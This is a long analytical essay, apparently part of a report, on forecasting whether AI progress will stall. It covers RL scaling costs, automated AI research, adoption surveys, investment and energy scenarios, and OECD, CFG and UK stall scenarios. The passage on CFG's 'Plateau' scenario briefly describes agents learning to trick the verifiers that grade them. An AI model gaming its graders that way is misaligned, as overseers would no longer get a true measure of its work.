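Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the most detailed case that these gains will run out. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is half as steep, so matching the first gain through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26% to 88%.

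Other researchers estimate that using 1,000 times more compute to answer a question improves performance about as much as using 100 times more compute in pre-training, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Ord infers that reinforcement learning alone would need a millionfold increase in compute to produce the same improvement.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two use equal compute, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought one more tenfold increase was possible before cheap scaling ended. After that, developers would depend mostly on having models reason for longer, which raises the cost of each use.

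METR's headline horizons leave out this cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to work out what models cost per hour of human work completed. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of about an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Grok 4 cost about $13 an hour at the point where its performance began to plateau. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but he had few models to compare and suspected that the OpenAI prices were several times too high.

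Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that high costs don't last. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $5,000 a year later. In one comparison, the cost of scoring 27% on a mathematics benchmark fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

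It also calls the 10,000-fold figure doubtful, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and the charts contain few data points. In a study at much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. If the same were true of the largest models, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold or less.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, raises a different objection: spending more per task need not mean spending more relative to a human. If one model completes a two-hour task for $10 and the next completes a four-hour task for $20, the cost per task doubles but the cost relative to a human stays the same. Only a rise in relative cost uses up the limited margin below human cost. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, though he illustrates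 the point with made-up data. Ord's hourly figures account for task length, which partly answers the objection, but they cover too few models to settle it.

Epoch AI's reply makes a strong case about how long high costs last but a weaker one about whether the frontier slows, because a capability that becomes affordable a year after it first appears was still expensive to reach. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expected the coming years to resemble a mix of 2025 and 2022–24, with appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. So METR's finding in November 2026 that progress was still fast doesn't refute him. METR also runs models until their scores stop improving, regardless of cost, so it could report rising horizons for some time after customers could no longer afford that level of performance.

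### AI systems as researchers

The most important assumption for a stall is that compute, not labour, limits the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version that includes human researchers and estimated that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute triples each year, their numbers imply a cut of about 41%. Human researchers make little difference in either case because companies can't hire them nearly as fast as they add chips. The number of AI researchers could grow much faster, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI labour can drive progress without more compute.

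In the AI Futures model, slower growth in compute and staff slows the horizon trend, while automated research speeds it up. AI systems first take over coding, which speeds up experiments, and later acquire "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. As coding improves, the shortage of compute for experiments matters more, so further gains have to come mainly from choosing experiments better.

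Even this model gives automation a smaller effect than the earlier *AI 2027* version did, and its median date for superhuman coding is up to five years later. About two of those years come from weaker effects of early automation, and about one more comes from counting the compute that experiments need. After full automation, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last at the median settings. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings get faster. Many of the inputs are acknowledged guesses, but the spread fairly represents how uncertain the offset is.

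Evidence from 2026 shows AI systems doing much more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure use, though, which can grow much faster than the rate at which a company finds better algorithms.

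One public test, the NanoGPT speedrun, points the other way. It is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. The test is hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

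Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, respond to complaints that AI only picks the low-hanging fruit by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If agents find only the easy improvements, a burst of progress could soon fade. A burst can also fade when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps of training use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and the other step then limits progress.

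### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI capability to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The paper assumes both triple each year, so the return equals 1. It also estimates that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 raises capability by about 6.5 ECI points. The middle number, the gain in research productivity per ECI point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

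For the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Capability had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help, and

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

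At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. Each 1% improvement from outside the loop leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This more than doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, but if the strength of the loop stays constant and growth in both compute and human labour halves, capability growth still halves. The loop can offset a slowdown only while its strength is increasing, and it can replace growth in compute only when its strength is above the threshold.

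The feedback seems to be getting stronger, which an average over 16 points hides. If researchers had gained only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the gain over those six would be 16% per point, just above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and using that rate instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9% average gain per point. But if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

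This makes the calculation much more useful for deciding what to measure than for ruling anything out. In a note published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration. In a survey from August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those answers predate the 2026 evidence, so they are probably a little low as a starting point today.

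New algorithms may also need more compute to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic efficiency in pre-training improving 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in algorithms add nothing until compute grows, however many AI researchers are working on them. The real dependence is probably milder. But a forecaster who expects automated research to make up for a compute stall is assuming both that the feedback passes its threshold and that the algorithms it produces work at the scale developers already have.

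## Plateaus in adoption and investment

Adoption has a ceiling because the number of people or firms using AI can't exceed the number that exist. Anyone who forecasts a ceiling for compute or task length has to argue for it, since neither has an obvious maximum.

ChatGPT has reached 1.2 billion weekly users. Around six billion people use the internet, but more than a billion of them live in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. That leaves a little under five billion potential users, so the number of users can double only about twice more. By contrast, no one has identified a limit that would prevent a time horizon from doubling ten more times.

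ChatGPT neared one billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Its user count kept growing during those months, but more slowly than OpenAI had hoped, and someone comparing the count with the plan could have mistaken the shortfall for a plateau. Saturation explains little of the delay, since the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve at a fifth of its ceiling is only a fifth lower than at the start.

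### The Bass model and use per user

The standard model of adoption under a ceiling is the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer durables. With p as the rate at which people adopt on their own and q as the strength of imitation, the share of eventual users who have adopted after t years, starting from nobody, is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

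The number of new users per year peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. With typical values for consumer products (p = 0.03 and q = 0.38), the peak comes after 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual users have adopted.

Total use depends on one more factor:

total use = possible users × share who use it × use per user

Only the share has a firm ceiling. The table uses the same p and q and assumes use per user grows 25% a year.

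| Year | Share of eventual users | Joined in the last two years | Total use (year 2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 4 | 23% | 15% | 4.3 |
| 6 | 44% | 21% | 13 |
| 8 | 65% | 21% | 29 |
| 10 | 81% | 16% | 57 |
| 12 | 91% | 10% | 99 |

Between years 10 and 12, the number of users rises by only 12%, but total use rises by 75%. A chart of users would look close to a plateau even though demand for chips was still growing quickly.

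Recent growth in AI revenue has come from both more users and more revenue per user. Major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two-thirds, and on a log scale new users account for roughly 70% of the growth. Use per user could account for a larger share in future, because agents can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer.

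Many firms can also adopt AI but use it very little. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had been through the bank's training programme. Of the firms surveyed, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) survey of almost 6,000 firms in four countries. It found that 78% of American firms used some form of AI, but the executives who responded across the four countries used it for only about an hour and a half a week.

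A weakness of the Bass model is that it counts everyone who has ever adopted, a number that can't fall. Surveys usually measure current use, which falls when people lose interest. A forecaster still has to estimate how many firms or people will eventually adopt, and curve-fitting tends to underestimate that number.

### A dip, a new question and a false jump

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". The share of firms with more than 250 employees that answered yes fell from 13.5% in June 2025 to about 12% in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies*.

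Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the data were starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption at large companies. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary, but quoted a finance professor, Arpit Gupta, who thought "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered".

A fall of 1.5 percentage points is weak evidence of a plateau. If 1,000 large firms answered each round of the survey (an illustrative number), the standard error would be about 1.1 points for a 13% share and about 1.5 points for the difference between two rounds, so chance alone would often produce a change this large. The share of all firms using AI grew by 68% over the year to September, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

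By late November there was a better case for a slowdown. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share using AI had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, and found similar signs in three other sources. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, had seen adoption level off after reaching 40% in early 2025. A survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues found that the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. That would mean a fifth of users stopped within three months, which is hard to believe and suggests the survey is noisy.

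In the remaining source, a tracker by Alex Bick and colleagues, daily use at work barely moved, from 12.1% of working-age adults in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. But any use at work, measured in the same survey, rose from 33% to 41% between August 2024 and November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Frequency of use may have been close to a plateau even as more people used AI at work.

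The Census Bureau then changed its survey question, asking from 17 November 2025 about AI use "in any business function". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that some firms had answered no to the earlier question while using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. A Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it meant losing the ability to track growth since 2023.

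The results under the two wordings look like this:

| Date | Wording | Firms | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Goods or services | Over 250 employees | 13.5% |
| August 2025 | Goods or services | Over 250 employees | About 12% |
| Autumn 2025 | Goods or services | All | About 10% |
| End of 2025 | Any function | All | About 18% |
| First half of 2026 | Any function | 250 employees or more | 37% |
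| July 2026 | Any function | All | About 22% |

Joining the two series would make adoption appear to jump from 10% to 18% in about two months. Among large firms, adoption would appear to triple less than a year after the dip that had worried Sløk. The new wording explains much or all of both increases.

Daniel Research Group's *AI Adoption in US Business Is Growing* (2026) seems to mistake a change in survey wording for growth in adoption. It puts the share of firms using AI "to produce goods or services" at 11.2% in 2025 and forecasts 18.4% for 2026. The 2025 figure fits the old question, while the 2026 forecast fits the new one. Poleg handles the change better by charting the two wordings as separate series and warning against reading the gap between them as growth.

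The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use, measured under the new wording, hovered between 17% and 20% from December to May, which could easily have been mistaken for another plateau. By July it had reached 22%. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), this matched what firms told the Bureau around the turn of the year that they expected within six months, so there was little sign of firms abandoning their plans.

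It is harder to say whether adoption has slowed since 2025. Adoption rose from 18% to 22% in about eight months, or six points a year, compared with roughly four points in the last year of the old series. But its relative growth rate fell from 68% a year to about 35%. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the broader question starts from a higher level. Forecasters should start a new series in November 2025, even though it is still short.

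The choice of survey question affects the measured level of adoption even more than the trend. The NBER survey's 78% and the Census Bureau's 18% both describe American firms around the end of 2025. Forecasters could therefore cite a respectable survey to argue either that adoption is nearing its ceiling or that it has barely begun.

### How weak revenue would reach compute

Slow adoption matters for compute because companies are building data centres for customers they don't yet have. Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that justifying the spending planned to 2030 would take about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, compared with about $50 billion in late 2025. That is a thirteenfold increase, or 67% a year for five years. If the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 100% and the average firm spent the same as today's users, AI revenue from businesses would grow only 5.6-fold. To make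 up the rest, each customer would have to spend more than twice as much.

Providers' revenue has recently grown much faster than 67% a year. If that growth slowed early, lenders and shareholders would expect lower profits and demand higher returns on new funding. Companies would then cut orders for chips and data centres, and compute growth would slow once the equipment already on order had arrived.

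This link has tightened as companies borrow more. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the AI boom "is not financed by debt" and that a crash would therefore mostly hurt shareholders (BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*). The IMF has since warned that debt is becoming more common and could worsen the shock if returns disappoint, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*.

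Share prices alone are a poor early warning of a plateau in investment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that the market value of the big cloud companies and chip designers stagnated between October 2025 and February 2026, and that smaller companies renting out AI chips lost almost all the gains they had made since March 2025. Over the same period, the leading companies announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026.

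Even a severe cut in spending might not stop compute growth. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the year before.

| Spending on chips next year | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.8-fold |
| Halved | 1.4-fold |
| Cut by 90% | 1.1-fold |

The stock of chips keeps growing because last year's purchases were so large and chips already installed keep running. The calculation doesn't account for chips that wear out or that bankrupt owners switch off, so actual growth would be somewhat lower. Still, an investment bust would more likely slow the growth of the world's compute than stop it. A single AI developer could fare much worse, because if it rents its chips and runs out of money, it loses access to them and they go to someone else.

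### Official downside cases

In a scenario from the IMF's October 2025 outlook, a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit lowers world growth by 0.4 percentage points, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). The IMF added that losses would be larger if technology investment fell more sharply or productivity disappointed. In its favourable case, AI starts to deliver the promised benefits and adds 0.3 points to growth.

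The October 2026 outlook forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) quotes the IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, listing "a reassessment of AI profitability" among the main risks. If the older scenario's 0.4-point reduction still applied, growth in 2027 would be about 3.0%.

*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the IMF's new baseline already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. A forecaster who reads the baseline as assuming uninterrupted AI growth, and then lowers it to account for a slowdown, would count part of the slowdown twice.

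The Bank of England has focused on lenders. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost around $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed from outside the companies, mostly through debt. A fall in AI valuations could then cause losses on loans as well as shares. For someone forecasting compute, this is more useful than the IMF's figure for lost world output because it identifies who might stop providing money. However, it does not show how many fewer chips companies would buy.

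The IEA comes closer to a forecast of compute, since it models electricity use from server shipments. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. The 2035 figures below come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, except for the Base Case, which comes from the summary of the same 2025 study.

| Case | Main assumptions | Demand in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
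| Lift-Off | Stronger adoption, with fewer supply bottlenecks | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Present trends in AI, investment and supply | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as Base, but faster efficiency gains | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 TWh, on a plateau |

In its 2026 update, the IEA added weak revenue to the Headwinds Case as a cause of lower investment. The case's numbers are largely unchanged, but they now diverge from the Base Case somewhat later because so much construction is already under way.

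Headwinds is a stall scenario with causes, a level and a rough date. Its electricity use in 2035 is 42% below the Base Case. Only electricity use plateaus, however, and the IEA expects computing to keep growing as newer servers replace older ones. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year. If the whole stock improved by 30% a year from 2030 to 2035, the same electricity would power 3.7 times as much computing, though the real gain would be smaller because old servers stay in use. Similarly, Masanet and colleagues estimate that between 2010 and 2018 data centres' electricity use rose by about 6% while the computing they did grew more than sixfold.

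Growth in the Base Case also slows sharply, from about 14% a year between 2025 and 2030 to only 5% a year after that. The IEA's solar projections flattened too early for more than a decade, so readers may reasonably question the slowdown after 2030. So far the agency has revised its data-centre projection much less than it revised its solar ones. The central figure for 2030 was 945 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in the 2026 update. It is now 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

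Evidence against Headwinds could arrive fairly soon. Data centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025, and at that rate it would pass 700 TWh in 2028. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres with an estimated 17 gigawatts of capacity in September 2026, which should rise to about 50 when they are complete. If the extra 33 gigawatts ran at 70% of capacity on average, they would use about 200 TWh a year. Adding that to the 2025 total gives almost 700 TWh, before counting any other growth. For Headwinds to hold, developers would have to abandon or delay some of these sites, or other data centres would have to use less.

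### The overshoot of around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom companies and their investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). Traffic had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found that it had since slowed to doubling roughly once a year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

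Companies laid fibre-optic cable as if internet traffic were growing as fast as they claimed, and much of the cable stayed unused for years. Investment collapsed after 2000 and several large carriers went bankrupt, but traffic kept roughly doubling each year through the crash. An analyst who judged traffic growth by telecom spending would have been badly wrong in both periods, overestimating growth during the boom and inferring a stall during the crash.

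Forecasts of electricity use overshot as well. In a 1999 Forbes article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. Koomey later estimated that data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. His figure leaves out home and office computers, which Huber and Mills included, but these used far too little electricity to explain the difference.

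Requests for grid connections may now be misleading in the same way as the 100-day claim. In Texas, requests from large projects, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Applying costs little compared with building, and the IEA warns that developers will complete only an uncertain share of these projects. A forecaster who treated all the requests as future demand would repeat the telecom companies' mistake.

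The present boom is less likely to end in a bust soon, because customers are competing for AI chips and paying more to rent them, whereas much of the new fibre had no traffic to carry. But if a bust did come, the equipment left behind would stay useful for less time. Fibre laid in 2000 was still useful ten years later. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, a chip bought today will offer less than a fifth of the computing per dollar of a new one in five years' time.

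## Writing a stall scenario

A forecaster writing a stall scenario has to choose which quantity stalls, when, at what level, and whether growth stops, slows or pauses. The forecaster also has to give a cause, describe what else keeps growing in the meantime, and decide whether to attach a probability. It helps to make these choices in roughly this order, because the early ones limit the later ones.

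The most explicit published example is an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios for mid-2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. As a working paper, it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and its evidence stops in October 2025.

### Quantity, date and level

Hobbs and colleagues measure capability in two ways. The first is a set of nine OECD indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, each scored from 1 to 5 (human level). The second is the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time in seven fields, including software engineering, mathematics and driving.

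The two measures describe slightly different stalls. All nine indicators stay at their starting scores until 2030, and those scores reflect AI in late 2024. Task lengths double once more from their 2025 values and then stop growing. In the written summary, progress levels off "soon after 2025". A reader checking the scenario in 2027 would first have to choose between these baselines.

The indicators are also too coarse to detect a stall. In the scenario where progress slows, software task lengths still grow about 25-fold by mid-2030, but five of the nine indicators gain less than a point. Someone who tracked only creativity or vision would see almost the same scores in both scenarios.

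Setting a ceiling on capability also implies a date for reaching it. Hobbs and colleagues set the ceiling in every field at twice the observed task length, so each field would reach it after one doubling. Task lengths for science questions double every two and a half months and would reach the ceiling around the end of 2025. For driving, the doubling time is 20 months, so the ceiling would come in mid-2027. Hobbs and colleagues describe the ceiling as about six months away, which is close for software but more than a year too early for driving.

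### Recomputing the OECD's software figures

For software, they start from METR's 137 minutes for GPT-5 and a doubling time of seven months. Eight doublings take 56 months, roughly the time from October 2025 to mid-2030, and reproduce the published figure for continued progress:

137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24 days

In the slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the second takes 9.1 and the third 11.8, so the time needed for n doublings is

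7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

That allows 4.7 doublings in 56 months. The acceleration scenario works the same way, except that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Task length | As published | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | About half a day |
| Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days | 1.4 weeks |
| Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days | 15 weeks |
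| Accelerates | 15.3 | 91,000 hours | Over 1 month | 45 years |

The published days are calendar days of 24 hours, and the month is a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. METR's task lengths instead measure the time people spend working. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so 730 hours is about 4.4 months of work. Hobbs and colleagues describe continued progress as AI doing tasks that take a person "roughly a month", but by their own arithmetic those tasks take three and a half months of work. At their doubling time, a 4.4-fold increase in task length takes 15 months, and a reader comparing their dates with METR's could easily miss this difference.

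The slowdown is also more severe than "30%" may suggest. If the doubling time lengthened by 30% once, to 9.1 months, AI would reach 163 hours by mid-2030, almost three times the figure in the table. Because the delay compounds, the doubling time has reached about two years by then. Even so, growth never stops. The formula is equivalent to

task length = 137 × (1 + t/23.3)^2.64

where t is the number of months since the start. This is a power law, which keeps rising at an ever lower percentage rate and has no ceiling.

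On the accelerating path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months and the curve becomes infinite in August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and don't extrapolate beyond one-month tasks, where they expect task length to stop being a useful measure. The 45 years in the table follows from their rule, but they don't forecast it.

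### A ceiling already passed

In the OECD's stall scenario, AI stalls until 2030 at a time horizon of no more than 274 minutes. A month before the OECD published the paper, METR's table of January 2026 already put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, above that ceiling at 320 minutes.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had changed its tasks in between. The 137 minutes come from the older suite. On the newer one, GPT-5 scored 214 minutes, so a ceiling at twice its level would be 428 minutes, and Opus 4.5 didn't reach that. METR's correction of March 2026 also lowered recent values by up to 20%, which could by itself bring 320 minutes below 274. (Elsewhere in the paper, Hobbs and colleagues give GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes. This is probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137.)

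Later models exceeded the adjusted ceiling of 7.1 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours in the month the paper came out, although the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was below the ceiling. By mid-2026 the best models had horizons beyond the suite's 16-hour limit.

This refutes a plateau at 2025 levels in the kind of software task that METR uses. It provides little evidence about the other six fields, some of which started from task lengths of two or three minutes, or about work that is harder to check. A later and higher plateau is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, but they didn't make this one of their main scenarios.

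The ceiling failed so quickly because it left room for only one more doubling. At a four-month pace, that doubling takes as long as the gap between the paper's last evidence and its publication. A writer can avoid this by choosing the date of the stall first and then calculating the level from the trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would stall at about 120 hours at the start of 2028 if it doubled every seven months until then, or about 650 hours if it doubled every four. The range is wide, but a model is unlikely to exceed it while the scenario is under review.

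### Stop, slowdown or temporary halt

*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, tells five stories, each with two endings, in stages of a few months to two years. In one of the stories, "Plateau", capability levels off by late 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, also has five scenarios, and "Slow Burn" is the one with the least progress and disruption.

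| | Plateau | Progress Stalls | Slow Burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | CFG | OECD | UK government |
| Latest evidence | April 2025 | October 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Start | By late 2026 | Soon after 2025 | After 2028 |
| Level | Reliable only on narrow tasks | Twice the task lengths of 2025 | Substantially above 2026 |
| Shape | Stop or temporary halt | Stop | Slower growth |
| Main causes | Data, training methods, funding | Technical limits, funding, policy or public caution | Compute, model design, data |
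| Still growing | Adoption, small models | Adoption, applications | Automation of routine digital work |
| Probability | None | None | None |

In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows but does not stop. The Government Office for Science scores capability in 2030 from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. One of its key findings is that capabilities will continue to increase. A department that tests a policy against all five scenarios will therefore not test it against a stall. Leaving out a stall may be a reasonable judgement about what is likely, but it means that "Slow Burn" is not the worst case for AI progress.

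The AI capability in "Slow Burn" is also hard to reconcile with the scenario's 2030 date. AI performs about as well as a competent assistant on well-scoped tasks and struggles with open-ended ones, while in a faster scenario from the same set it completes tasks that take a person a month or longer. But the Government Office for Science cites METR's 12-hour horizon. If that doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 350 hours, or two months of work, by the end of 2028. The scenario is consistent if AI does far better on METR's tidy software tasks than on ordinary office work, and the Government Office for Science warns that the measure doesn't carry over to other work. Stating a task length for each kind of work would have made that assumption explicit.

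"Plateau" is the most useful on the shape of a stall, and it gives its stall two possible endings. Early in 2027, with capability flat, the fictional company FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash and the plateau lasts. In the other, the run succeeds and progress resumes after less than a year. The two futures look the same until the run finishes. The second is more dangerous because governments have relaxed by then. A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards.

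In the British scenario set's outlook to 2040, slow progress makes it more likely that a sudden breakthrough will surprise institutions. A stall scenario that ends in 2030 with progress still flat leaves out this risk. A stall scenario should specify how long the stall lasts and what would end it.

In "Plateau", capability is flat and funding for very large data centres is becoming scarce by late 2026. In reality, both capability and spending were still growing rapidly then. The scenario was more accurate about other details, such as coding agents becoming routine in software teams by mid-2026. CFG never offered it as a forecast, so the errors aren't evidence of poor forecasting, but anyone using it now should move its dates.

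The newest of the three scenario sets also puts its slowdown furthest ahead, which resembles the IEA's repeated forecasts that annual solar additions would stay flat. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared bias, because the three sets come from publishers with different aims rather than from successive editions of one forecast.

### The cause decides what continues

Hobbs and colleagues list almost every possible cause of a stall. Larger models might stop improving, compute or data might run short, investment might fall, or the public or governments might hold development back. They add that a technical stall could coincide with high investment. They compare the stall to the history of passenger aircraft and the slowdown to that of antibiotics. Researchers discovered antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then less often as they used up the easier finds.

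A list this long makes the scenario hard to refute but less useful, because the causes have different consequences. Companies may keep buying chips after a technical failure but not after a funding crash, and a ban on large training runs may let chips accumulate until the rules change. A utility planning its grid for 2030 would need a separate forecast for each of these cases, even though AI capability is flat in all three.

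The causes also have different early signs. A funding stall should show up in bond markets and cancelled orders before it affects models, whereas a failure of training methods would appear first in the results of new models. A writer who wants to cover several causes should write a separate version for each, or at least say which cause the numbers are based on.

"Plateau" describes a much more specific mechanism. Companies have used up the good text on the internet, so they train agents by trial and error, using software called verifiers to grade the attempts. Each field needs its own verifier, and the agents often learn to trick it instead of mastering the task. AI systems start writing verifiers too, but theirs are even easier to trick. Meanwhile, a trade war raises the cost of data centres, and investors lose patience. This detail lets readers check parts of the story separately, such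 as whether skill in one field carries over to another.

CFG's compute assumptions show how capability can stall while an input keeps growing. The largest training run starts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2024 and grows 2.5-fold a year at first, with a yearly "decrease rate" of 0.7. One way to apply that rate is as a damped trend in the logarithm, so that growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold and then 1.6-fold. The total increase then approaches

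2.5^(1/(1 − 0.7)) = 21-fold

which puts the ceiling at about 10²⁸ FLOP. If the 0.7 multiplied the growth factor itself, the sequence would be 2.5, 1.75, 1.2 and 0.86, and the largest run would start to shrink in the fourth year. A decay rate needs a formula next to it, because these two readings lead to very different futures.

The two slowest British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", separate capability from its effects in another way. In both, progress slows after 2028 and capability scores 1. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict causes the slowdown by disrupting chip supplies, and freely available models nearly catch up with the best private ones. Adoption scores 3, compared with 1 in "Slow Burn", and AI displaces considerably more workers. The same slowdown in capability can therefore come with either modest or serious disruption, a difference that a scenario specifying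 only the slowdown would hide.

### Whether to give a probability

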